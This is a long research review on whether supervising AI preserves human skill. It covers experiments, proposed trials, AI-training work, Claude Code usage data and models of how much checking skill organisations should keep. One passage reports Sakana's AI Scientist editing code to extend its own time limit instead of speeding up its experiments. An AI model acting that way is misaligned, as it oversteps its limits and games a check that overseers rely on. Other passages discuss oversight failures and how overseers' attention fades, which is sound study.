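Trattner has simulated the theory but not tested it on people. The simulation used 1,000 sets of assumptions about how people trust, learn and forget, with 24 practice claims over three weeks and a test 90 days later. When the AI was always right, simulated people whose task forced them to check typically scored 5.8 percentage points higher on the test than those who could copy. Those who could copy scored 3.6 points higher when the AI made mistakes and was known to make them. These differences follow from the model's assumptions, so they are not evidence that real people learn this way.

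The assumption Trattner considers riskiest is that people learn equally from every check, whatever prompted it. People who distrust the AI may check more thoroughly or read the explanation afterwards more attentively. If they learn more, then learning depends on how carefully people check and read, as well as on whether they check. Trattner proposes telling some people that a faultless AI makes mistakes, and giving some of the warned and some of the unwarned a task that forces them to check. If only the check matters, the false warning should help people who could have copied and make no difference to those forced to check. Trattner estimates that ruling out a difference of more than two points would take about 530 people in each group.

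ε is probably not small for beginners, who learn well from studying worked solutions. In an experiment by Lira and colleagues, people who only read an AI-written cover letter improved as much as those who used the AI tool.

A more important limit for supervisors is that the theory assumes a correct explanation follows every case. A programmer who approves a change may not hear about it again for months, if ever. Trattner also excludes everyday oversight and skills that people already have. To apply the theory to an experienced programmer, we therefore also have to assume that the checks that build a skill maintain it. That is plausible if using a skill preserves it, as Bainbridge thought, but nothing in the model supports it.

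### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest way to make people check is to have them answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other obstacles with 199 people. The task was to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a pictured meal with one that tasted similar. Some people saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Overall, the obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but people still sometimes followed it. They gave the worst ratings to the obstacles that worked best.

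This is useful evidence about automation bias, but Buçinca and colleagues did not test what people could do afterwards without the AI. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this in three experiments on nutrition. People chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. For each fact, such as avocados being high in fat, one question measured what people already knew, one gave them practice and one tested what they had learned. The researchers scored learning as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 50 to 75 per cent correct counted as half.

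In the experiment on judging first, 268 people each answered practice questions under three conditions. In the first, they answered, saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, and could then change their answer. They later made 12 per cent of the possible improvement on the facts they had practised this way. This was no better than the 16 per cent they made on facts where they were only told whether their answer was right. They made 35 per cent on facts where they were told this and also read an explanation.

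This is weaker evidence against the checking account than it seems, because people had answered unaided in all three cases. The experiment therefore cannot show that the attempt was useless, only that it was not enough, since what people learned depended on what came next. An explanation helped when people also found out whether they had been right, but not when it came with a recommendation from an AI they had been told was usually right. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without combining it with what they knew. A programmer who records her verdict, sees a different one from an AI reviewer and switches to it may learn as little.

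Trattner replies that this case is outside the theory because the AI gave the explanation, and did so before people knew whether they were right. That is a fair reading, but it means the theory doesn't cover the position most supervisors are in.

A delayed test gave no better support for judging claims before seeing the AI's answer. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) reports a study in which 552 American adults practised on ten health claims. Some saw the AI's answer immediately, while others saw the evidence and gave an initial judgment first. When 474 of them returned, typically after eight days, they judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI. The odds of a correct answer were 0.79 times as high for people who had judged first as for those who had seen the AI's answer immediately (95 per cent confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). The result leans against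 judging first, though Trattner treats it as inconclusive. The AI was always right in this study, so accepting its answers during practice never led to a wrong answer.

People also judged first in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a four-week study with no comparison group. In each of three sessions, 67 people decided whether four news items were real or fake, discussed each with an AI that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

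Tiredness at the end of a session, or having just relied on the AI, could explain part of that fall. The judgments people made at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill. Scores on those judgments fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance (interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). Either way, people who had judged every item before discussing it showed no sign of improving. One participant wrote that the chatbot had checked the stories, so "I was fairly passive in this process".

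### Leaving the reasoning to the person

In the nutrition experiments, people learned more when the AI gave them a reason but no answer. In one experiment, 221 people sometimes saw only the relevant fact and had to work out which meal it pointed to. They later made 34 per cent of the possible improvement on those facts, compared with 14 per cent when they had only been told whether they were right. A replication found the same pattern. In a separate experiment, where the AI gave a recommendation with its explanation, the improvement was 21 per cent, not significantly different from the 19 per cent with feedback alone.

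The recommendation probably let people skip the reasoning. Someone who reads that the left-hand meal has more fat does not need to consider how much fat avocados contain. The screen design may also have contributed, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended meal otherwise. People took the test minutes after practising, and the AI never made a mistake.

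These people did not explain anything, so people can learn a fact without writing out an explanation. But they did have to use a reason to reach an answer. An AI reviewer could ask the same of a programmer by telling her that a shop ranks its products with the averaging function and letting her work out whether an average of zero is acceptable for an unrated product.

The content of an explanation matters too, even when the AI also gives its answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One 62-year-old character wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The ordinary explanation listed the merits of Pilates. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may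 build muscle better but does less for flexibility.

The 628 people in the analysis answered five questions alone, 14 with the kind of help they were assigned, and five more alone. The table shows their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

| Help during practice | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| The AI's answer with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
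| Own answer first, then the AI's answer and a contrast with their own | 43% |
| The AI's answer with a contrast to a likely mistake | 47% |

People who read about a likely mistake did significantly better than those who read ordinary explanations. People who answered first did not do significantly better, even though the contrast they saw concerned their own answer. They also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the contrast immediately. The difference between these two groups, 43 versus 47 per cent, could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that answering first made people perform worse.

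The comparisons with the group that had no AI are less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20 per cent while they had AI help, but did not apply this rule to people working alone. That would have removed some weak or careless participants from the AI groups only.

The conversations in the month-long study fit the same pattern. People whose AI asked them guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes at the start of a session (a correlation of 0.46), while those whose AI gave the answer immediately tended to be worse (−0.31). But Rani and colleagues examined 21 conversational strategies, so some correlations would arise by chance. The AI also adapted to what people wrote, so it may have asked more questions of those who were already good at spotting fakes.

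On this evidence, recording a verdict before seeing the AI's answer is not enough to rely on, but a person may not need to write an explanation. The depth account fits the results best, if depth means working through the reasons rather than writing them down. The evidence for it comes only from novices learning new facts, and none of these experiments compared explained correction with silent correction. No participant had a pupil, so the experiments didn't test the responsibility account.

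### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Trattner defines two measures that such an experiment would need. One, the Epistemic Transfer Effect, is the difference between two kinds of practice in how well people later judge new cases without the AI. It is the average of *Y*(*c*) − *Y*(*k*), where *Y*(*c*) is a person's later score after practice of kind *c* and *Y*(*k*) is the score the same person would have had after kind *k*. Each person can do only one kind, so the researcher assigns people at random and compares group averages.

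The Tool-Removal Cost is the difference between people's scores with and without the AI immediately after practice. It measures how much the AI currently improves their scores. Despite its name, it does not show that anyone has lost a skill, because a programmer may do much better with an AI than without one and still be as good alone as she ever was.

The two measures can give quite different results for the same tool. In an example from Trattner, having the AI available adds 20 points to people's scores. People later score 70 per cent after practising with the AI, 70 per cent after practising without it, and 60 per cent after no extra practice. The transfer effect is zero compared with unaided practice, but ten points compared with no extra practice. People learned from working with the AI, but no more than they would have learned without it.

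Trattner's proposed trial has four groups. One sees an AI's answer first, and another sees the evidence and makes a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. A third practises without AI, and the fourth does something unrelated. The trial would test the effect of judging first, but not whether people need to explain. A trial with expert programmers could use the following groups.

| Group | What they do with each change | What the group is for |
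|---|---|---|
| No practice | Unrelated work for the same length of time | Shows how much the skill fades by itself |
| Approval | Read the AI's verdict, then accept or reject the change | Shows whether approving preserves anything, compared with no practice |
| Judging first | Record a verdict, then see the AI's | Shows whether a check helps, compared with approval |
| Silent correction | Find and repair the fault | Shows whether making the repair adds to a verdict |
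| Explained correction | Repair the fault and explain it to an AI that will not retain the explanation | Shows whether explaining adds to a silent repair |
| Teaching | Do the same for an AI that will train on the explanations | Shows whether having a pupil adds to explaining |
| Unaided practice | Debug similar programs without AI | Shows how much ordinary practice preserves |

To test recall, the researchers could let half of the explainers read the AI's notes on the fault while they write. If recall helps preserve skill, the half without notes should keep more of it. Results from the silent correctors will be harder to interpret, because the researchers cannot stop these people from reasoning to themselves. If the silent correctors do as well as the explainers, it would mean that writing the reasons down adds nothing, but thinking of the reasons could still matter.

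The participants should be experienced programmers, but most of them debug at work, and that would outweigh the effect of any practice in the experiment. The researchers could instead choose a skill that the participants learned but no longer use, as the 747 pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacon. For many programmers, one such skill would be finding faults that appear only when a program handles two requests at once. Everyone would be tested before practice begins, to confirm that they still have the skill.

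Practice might consist of a few code changes a week for a year, some faulty and some sound. After each one, every group that reviews changes would read the same correct account of the code, written by a human expert. Otherwise the correctors might do better only because they learned more often what was wrong. To apply to companies whose reviewers rarely get such feedback, the trial would need a second version without it.

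Trattner suggests a final test 7 to 14 days after practice, with longer follow-ups for professionals. Experts lose skills slowly, so the main test in this trial should come at the end of the year, at least two weeks after the last practice session, and a second test should follow six months later. If the group without practice has not declined by then, the trial would have to continue.

The test should use new programs. Some should contain no fault, so that people do not score well just by being more suspicious. Some should come with only a customer's complaint, since reviewing short changes gives little practice in locating a fault. Others should contain kinds of fault that never came up during practice. If the correctors did better on those too, the likely cause would be general alertness or effort.

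To measure the Tool-Removal Cost, the researchers would give everyone in the groups that use an AI another set of programs right after the last practice session, with the AI available for a random half. In Trattner's study, people did all the assisted cases before the unassisted ones. Their accuracy was 19 to 28 points lower on the unassisted cases, but some of that drop may have been fatigue. The extra programs also give people practice, so Trattner suggests having some people skip them and using those people's later scores to measure the transfer effect.

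The trial would need about 90 people in each group to detect a five-point difference between two groups, if the programmers' scores varied as much as those of Trattner's simulated people (a standard deviation of about 12 points). Seven groups would need 630 people at the final test, or nearly 800 at the start if a fifth dropped out. A company that only wanted to know whether to require written reasons could run four of the groups (no practice, approval, silent correction and explained correction), starting with about 450 people.

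## How much of today's supervision of AI is teaching, and how much is approval?

In an experiment, researchers can assign people to explain an AI's faults or to approve its output, but in ordinary work, what supervisors do depends on who pays them and what the software requires. Some people train AI for a living, some repair its output for clients, and others oversee it as part of an ordinary job. Active correction is common in some of this work and rare in the rest, and hardly anyone has measured how correction or approval affects skill.

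### People paid to train AI

Much of the paid supervision of AI is piecework at low rates. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that platform workers do most of the labour behind AI, in small tasks such as classifying, verifying and annotating data. Someone who labels photographs uses little professional skill, so the job can't preserve or erode much of it.

AI companies also hire professionals for what they know. Nieman Lab reports that a recruiter for Outlier, which supplies training data, approached Carla McCanna because of her experience in writing, research and fact-checking. She had recently finished a master's degree in journalism. Contractors for Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts for AI developers, help create tasks that test AI models in medicine, law, investment banking and management consulting, according to Fortune (2026).

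These jobs differ in how much thought they require. Katie Williams, who has a background in news and social-media marketing, transcribes what happens in videos for Mercor and rates AI-generated videos. Other contractors write rubrics, lists of criteria for marking an answer. A rubric for the averaging function might award two points for handling an empty list sensibly. To write it, a programmer has to anticipate how an answer could go wrong, which takes more thought than giving a finished function a mark out of five. Freelance experts working on *UpBench* (2025), a test of AI systems on real freelance jobs, wrote rubrics, assessed finished work and gave feedback on each criterion.

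Demand may be moving towards harder work, such as writing rubrics. In the Conversations with Tyler podcast interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive discusses why AI laboratories need rubrics more than raw text. He has an interest in saying so, since his company supplies the people who write them. There seem to be no public figures on how trainers divide their hours between rating, choosing, rewriting and writing criteria, so the share of this work that counts as teaching is unknown.

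There is little evidence on how the work affects trainers' own skill, but the effect probably depends on what they would otherwise be doing. The news site Futurism mentions Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024 and has taken up critiquing work. This work may be the only practice available to someone in his position, while a journalist with a full-time job would be giving up better practice to do it.

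Any benefit may also be short-lived. In a feature quoted by Longreads, the journalist Josh Dzieza expects each of these jobs to last only until machines can mimic the skill involved, after which experts will "run out of skills to sell". They might still have the skills, but would no longer have paid work that used them.

### Handing the judging to AI

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small online tasks, had used a language model to complete a summarising task. A rater who did the same would get almost no practice, however demanding the task was meant to be. Requiring written reasons would not necessarily help, because an AI can write those too.

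Developers also openly use AI in place of human raters. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, did this for judgments about harmlessness in 2022. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a continuing economic shift towards feedback from AI and towards "self-distillation", in which a model learns from its own output.

With a rubric, an expert can write the criteria once and a machine can apply them to any number of answers. Outsiders can't easily tell how the leading laboratories now divide the judging between people and AI. If people increasingly set the standard and AI applies it, experts will keep the most demanding part of the work, but they will do it only occasionally and see fewer of the cases that could reveal where their criteria fail.

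### Freelancers who repair AI output

According to *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026), clients now use AI for routine work and pay freelancers to check and correct the result, at lower rates than they once paid for original work. A content writer, for example, now spends her time removing AI errors instead of writing. This account draws on interviews from an unfinished study.

Translators went through this earlier. As machine translation improved, many moved from translating to "post-editing", or revising a machine's draft. Clients pay less for post-editing than for translation from scratch, although repairing a fluent but inaccurate sentence can take more care than writing a new one. Rajpal expects freelancers in other fields to fare worse, because most have no professional association or employer to support them. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction,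 may eventually take over the repairs too, leaving freelancers who have lost their old skills without new ones.

This argument challenges the claim that correcting AI preserves skill, because these freelancers do correct the AI and Rajpal expects them to lose skill anyway. The prediction is plausible for fluent writing, since removing errors from a draft gives little practice in composing one. It is less convincing for judgment, because Rajpal also argues that catching a plausible-looking bug can require more seniority than writing the function, and a programmer who catches such bugs every day is practising something difficult. The pupils who corrected decimal problems did at least as well as those who solved them. Nobody has tested the freelancers, so the dispute remains open. Low pay could make skill loss more likely, because a freelancer on a discounted rate has a reason to fix only what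 the client will notice.

Time pressure affects salaried experts too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that had graded students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or on areas where they thought the AI was weak. A supervisor who works this way approves most grades without reading the answers but thinks hard about the rest, so a count of her decisions would overstate how passive she is.

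### What Anthropic's staff report

The most detailed account of supervising AI at work comes from a company that makes AI. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code. Staff said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work to it. They described going back and forth with Claude and checking its output, especially when the stakes were high. One estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70 per cent of the job.

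These people say they do a lot of active correction, but the transcripts show that they were also intervening less over time. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. The average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the tasks had become harder.

Some of the staff worried about their skills. One engineer said that people who debug a hard problem by hand learn how the system works from reading documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant to the fix, and that they miss this learning when Claude takes them straight to the problem. A senior engineer who had learned to program "the hard way" could tell what a right answer should look like, but thought that a junior colleague would need deliberate effort to reach that point.

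Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervision, and supervision requires the coding skills that may fade if people use Claude too much. Bainbridge made the same argument about process plants. One employee worried more about being unable to use AI safely for the work than about being unable to do it alone. Some engineers maintain their skills by occasionally doing a task by hand, even when they know Claude could do it.

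Others were unconcerned. One said their engineering skills were "for sure atrophying" but could come back if needed. Relearning may well be quick, but supervisors who have lost a skill may not realise they need it, because they no longer see the faults it would have helped them find. Another engineer rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that programming will go back to how it was before AI. That is a good answer to people who worry about losing the ability to write code by hand, but it doesn't resolve the paradox, which arises only while people are using AI.

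The staff may have been too positive about Claude, because their responses were not anonymous and their employer sells it. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to take part. A more basic problem is that people judge their own skill poorly, as the overconfident resuscitation instructors showed. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes the erosion of expertise as asymptomatic, meaning that workers do not notice it until they need the skill. Staff may therefore have lost skill without noticing, or feel rusty and still do well on a test. Anthropic's later trial with the Trio library tested programmers, but on new knowledge rather than existing skills.

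### Approving and interrupting

Usage records show what a much larger group of people do, though not what they are thinking. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before each action, such as running a command. Users could also approve everything automatically, or interrupt Claude while it worked. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A turn is the work Claude does from a user's message until it stops.

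| What users did | How often |
|---|---|
| Approved a request for permission | 97% of requests |
| Rejected a plan that Claude proposed | 39% of plans |
| Approved everything automatically, as new users | About 20% of sessions |
| Approved everything automatically, after 750 sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupted Claude, as new users | 5% of turns |
| Interrupted Claude, as experienced users | About 9% of turns |

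Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the 97 per cent approval rate does not by itself show that people were careless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

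The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Still, the decline over a session suggests that repeated approval reduces attention. This differs from losing skill, since a programmer who misses a dangerous command after two hours of approving commands might recognise it immediately the next morning.

An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making this check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so an AI now does most of the approving. Users who had been clicking without reading will lose little practice. They may gain some if they give more attention to Claude's plans, which they were already far more willing to reject.

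Whether interrupting an AI counts as active correction depends on what the person does next. Gaube and colleagues list correcting an output and halting a process as separate kinds of intervention. Someone can halt an AI without knowing what it should have done instead. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent of cases, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task.

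Only the first of these reasons involves teaching, and some of the "missing context" was probably facts about a project rather than the diagnosis of a mistake. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to inform or correct Claude in about 3 out of 100 turns. Active correction overall is at least this common, because users can also wait for Claude to finish and correct it in their next message.

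Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. The data fit both readings, because the rate nearly doubles but experienced users still leave more than nine turns in ten uninterrupted. The figures also don't show that experience caused the change. They cover people who signed up since September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

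In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They argue that a pause button is useless to people who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. They divide oversight into steering (setting the agent's task and limits before it starts), monitoring (watching it work), and auditing (reconstructing afterwards what it did).

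Steering looks most like teaching, because the person gives instructions, but at that stage there is no mistake to diagnose. Auditing gives more practice in finding faults. Passi and Singh describe how The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, tried to edit the code to extend a time limit that its experiments had exceeded, instead of making them run faster. A supervisor who looked only at the final result could easily miss this. To find it, she would have to trace what the system did and compare that with what it should have done, much as she would when debugging.

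### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because working with AI agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. The person using an agent usually also oversees it, so she has to judge its actions while doing her own work. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan says or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. She spends less time looking for evidence and thinking through alternatives, so she gets worse at both.

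The decline could then affect the AI. Developers may treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. A tired overseer tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on her approvals would lead the agent to produce more such summaries. Later overseers would have even less reason to look closely.

The first part of this argument is well supported. The testers who approved dangerous commands behaved as Mitchell and colleagues would predict, and got worse as their sessions went on. The evidence that people lose ability is weaker, because much of it concerns inattention, overreliance or people's own reports. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, but those people could be thinking less at the time without having become worse writers. Mitchell and colleagues present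 the effect on training as possible but do not demonstrate it. That effect would be harmful even if overseers kept all their skills, because it requires only that they stop paying attention.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by distinguishing the two. A search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan that is still unfolding. They agree that better explanations would help, but point out that tired users rarely read explanations closely. They also argue that nobody has yet shown that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary, and that training on human preferences works only if the people giving approval have looked at what they are approving.

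Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking people to record their own view before seeing the agent's, and rotating them between assisted and unassisted work. In experiments, judging first has not reliably helped people learn, though it may still prevent some careless approvals. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. This would show whether the person checked the output before approving it, which can't be determined from a record of clicks.

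### Broader skills in exchange

Supervisors may gain new skills as they lose old ones. Many of Anthropic's staff said they could now work in areas of software they would once have avoided. A back-end engineer, who normally works on the parts of a program that users never see, built a complex interface with Claude. When the designers were surprised, the engineer answered, "Claude did this - I just prompted it." The engineer can now deliver more, but this isn't evidence that the engineer has learned to design interfaces.

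Other staff compared the change to earlier ones in programming, when new languages began to handle low-level tasks such as managing memory and programmers could think about larger problems. One engineer pointed out that most programmers also lost their deep understanding of how memory works. That loss has been tolerable because the languages manage memory reliably. The comparison is less reassuring for a coding AI whose work still needs checking.

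Some evidence suggests that people in other professions are gaining new skills. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes researchers who moved from writing multiple-choice questions to directing agents that wrote them. The researchers judged that they had been reskilled rather than deskilled, because they now had to specify tasks precisely, analyse failures and manage evaluation. They compared the change to the rise of bioinformatics in the 1990s, which combined biology with computing. But they were assessing their own experience in a pilot study.

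In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some recruiters said they had used AI to learn on the job. Others had lost some control over how they made decisions. One "didn't notice" changes that an AI had made to the criteria for evaluating applicants. Setting criteria is the kind of higher-level work that supervisors are supposed to keep, so people can evidently become passive about that too.

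Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. But sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users of intermediate skill or better.

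Understanding the problem was the main kind of expertise that helped, and competent users got most of the benefit that experts did. In sessions that produced code, people in other occupations succeeded almost as often as software professionals (29 per cent compared with 34 per cent). Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so it may have rated some users as more expert because their sessions went well.

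These results support the idea that supervisors keep using higher-level skills, but they measure success with the AI rather than unaided performance. The results also suggest that users get less practice at diagnosing faults. Claude made about 80 per cent of the decisions about execution, and the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent in seven months. A programmer who spends her days deciding what to build may become a better planner, but she also has to find the faulty line when a program fails and the AI is unavailable.

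## How much practice would an organisation have to preserve?

Suppose a company's programmers review the changes its coding AI makes, and an automated checker examines the same changes for faults. If the checker goes down, the company plans to have experienced staff review the changes without it. Whether they can do so depends on how much skill the company kept up while the checker was working, and keeping up skill costs money. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of the decision about how much verification capacity to preserve, meaning people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated checker.

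### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

In the model, an organisation catches errors using basic evidence that anyone could use (such as a simple test), the automated checker, and the skill of its staff. Adding to any of these raises the share of errors caught, but each addition helps less than the one before, so extra skill helps less when the checker already catches nearly everything.

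Under the model's formula, extra skill adds less when a team has a better checker. A team that catches 50 per cent of faults without a checker, while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of sound changes, would catch 61 per cent with one more unit of skill. With a fairly good checker, the team and checker together catch 91 per cent, and the same unit of skill adds only about two percentage points. With an excellent checker, it adds about a tenth of a percentage point.

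Staff also lose 15 per cent of their skill in each period of the model, and gain skill through practice and training. Practice is doing routine work by hand that the AI could do faster, so it reduces output. A little training costs less than practice, but further training becomes expensive. The organisation chooses the amounts of each that minimise its total costs, including the harm from missed errors, knowing that the checker will be unavailable about a fifth of the time. When it gets a better checker, some of the practice no longer prevents enough errors to justify its cost, so the organisation drops that practice.

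Gan and Gan simulated the results for three checkers, using assumed costs and rates of forgetting rather than measurements of real organisations. A "period" in the simulation has no fixed length.

| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | After 5 periods without it | After 10 periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
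| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker gives up routine practice entirely. When the checker fails after working for a long time, the staff catch 21.5 per cent of errors, not far above the 12.6 per cent that people without specific training would catch. They start retraining at once, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

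This organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from its errors, so it has not been careless. Over a long simulated history, it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the organisation with the weakest checker. But while the checkers are down, it misses 41.3 per cent and the other organisation misses 23.0 per cent. A company that cares only about its average should choose the better checker and accept the loss of skill, though a hospital that relies on the company's software during an outage might prefer that the company choose differently.

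An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. If an organisation using the middle checker bears 30 per cent of the harm, its staff catch 23 per cent of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50 per cent. Many software companies may be in this position, because their customers suffer much of the damage from a bug.

The argument assumes that skill and the checker can substitute for each other. Some tools make expertise more valuable, such as a checker that lists a hundred possible faults and leaves an expert to work out which are real. It also assumes that people who practise less get worse. Gan and Gan accept that if skill holds up despite less practice, this loss may be weak for that task. The three-year Japanese colonoscopy study found no decline, so that possibility should be taken seriously.

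### Why retraining comes too late

An organisation might plan to let skills lapse and retrain people when the checker fails, but it would lack those skills until the training took effect.

Suppose staff need a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors and lose 10 per cent of their skill each period. Retraining begins when the checker fails and first counts four periods later. Existing skill must then cover the decisions made immediately and in the next three periods. Staff who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729, so they are good enough only for the first decision. To have 1 left after three rounds of loss, they must start with

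1 / 0.9³ = 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372

or about 37 per cent more skill than the task requires. The reserve grows quickly with the delay. If retraining took twelve periods to count, staff would have to start at 1 / 0.9¹¹, or about 3.2.

The 10 per cent is only an example, but *Procedural skill retention and decay* estimated a loss of accuracy that also works out at roughly 10 per cent a month, although on a different scale. Experienced programmers would probably lose skill more slowly and need a smaller reserve.

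The organisation also needs a smaller reserve if it is already training people. If trainees due to qualify add 0.1 each period, staff can start at 1 and stay there, because the newcomers replace exactly what the others lose. The reserve can also be smaller if the outage is short, or if checking by hand during the outage restores people's skill.

### From a detection target to a level of skill

To work out how much skill it needs, an organisation has to choose a kind of error, the share of those errors people must catch, and the number of false alarms it will tolerate. Without a limit on false alarms, a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every change.

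Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty changes a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes she flags. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.282, and 5 per cent becomes −1.645. d′ is the distance between the two rates on this scale. A reviewer who flags faulty and sound changes equally often has a d′ of zero, however many she flags.

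To catch 90 per cent of errors with 5 per cent false alarms, a reviewer needs

d′ = 1.282 − (−1.645) ≈ 2.93

The team that catches half the faults has a d′ of only 1.645. In the model, independent sources of evidence add up as squares of d′, so the gap is larger than it looks. The target, squared, is 8.56. Basic evidence supplies 0.25 of that, so skill must supply 8.31. The team's skill supplies 2.46, so it would need about 3.4 times as much skill. If that skill also had to last four periods until retraining counted, with a loss of 10 per cent each period, the team would have to start with 8.31 × 1.372, or about 11.4.

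An organisation can get through an outage with less skill if it tolerates more false alarms. If reviewers may flag 20 per cent of sound changes, catching 90 per cent of errors takes 4.26 units of skill instead of 8.31. The staff who had relied on the best checker would immediately catch 50.6 per cent of errors instead of 21.5. But somebody has to recheck the sound changes they hold back, so this works only if the organisation can accept slower releases.

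An organisation can measure d′ by giving reviewers changes whose faults it already knows. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound changes would estimate the team's d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to show that the team is far below the 90 per cent target, but not whether its d′ has fallen since the previous period. Detecting a small decline would require more cases, longer gaps between tests, or combined results from many people.

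Testing the team and the checker separately and together can also reveal automation bias. The team's squared d′ is 2.71 and the middle checker's is 6.25, so together they should reach 8.96. If the combined score falls well short, the checker's information may overlap with what the reviewers already had, or the reviewers may not be using all the evidence, perhaps because they defer to the checker. A fall in the checker's score on recent work would show that it has begun to fail without anyone noticing.

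These calculations convert a target into a level of skill, but not into hours of practice. To estimate the hours, an organisation would have to record what its people do, test them repeatedly, and work out how much each activity adds to their later scores. Gan and Gan suggest introducing a new checker to teams in random order, so that teams still waiting for it provide a comparison.

### Rules that count practice

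Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have set minimum amounts of practice without such measurements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, operators of American power reactors must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. That is a little over four hours a week. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before they resume work.

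The minimum applies to time spent in the job, not to practice at diagnosing faults. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, active work requires holding a licensed position on the shift crew, but an operator may have nothing to diagnose on a quiet shift. Other rules partly make up for this. Gan and Gan note that operators must also pass an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, using a simulator where necessary.

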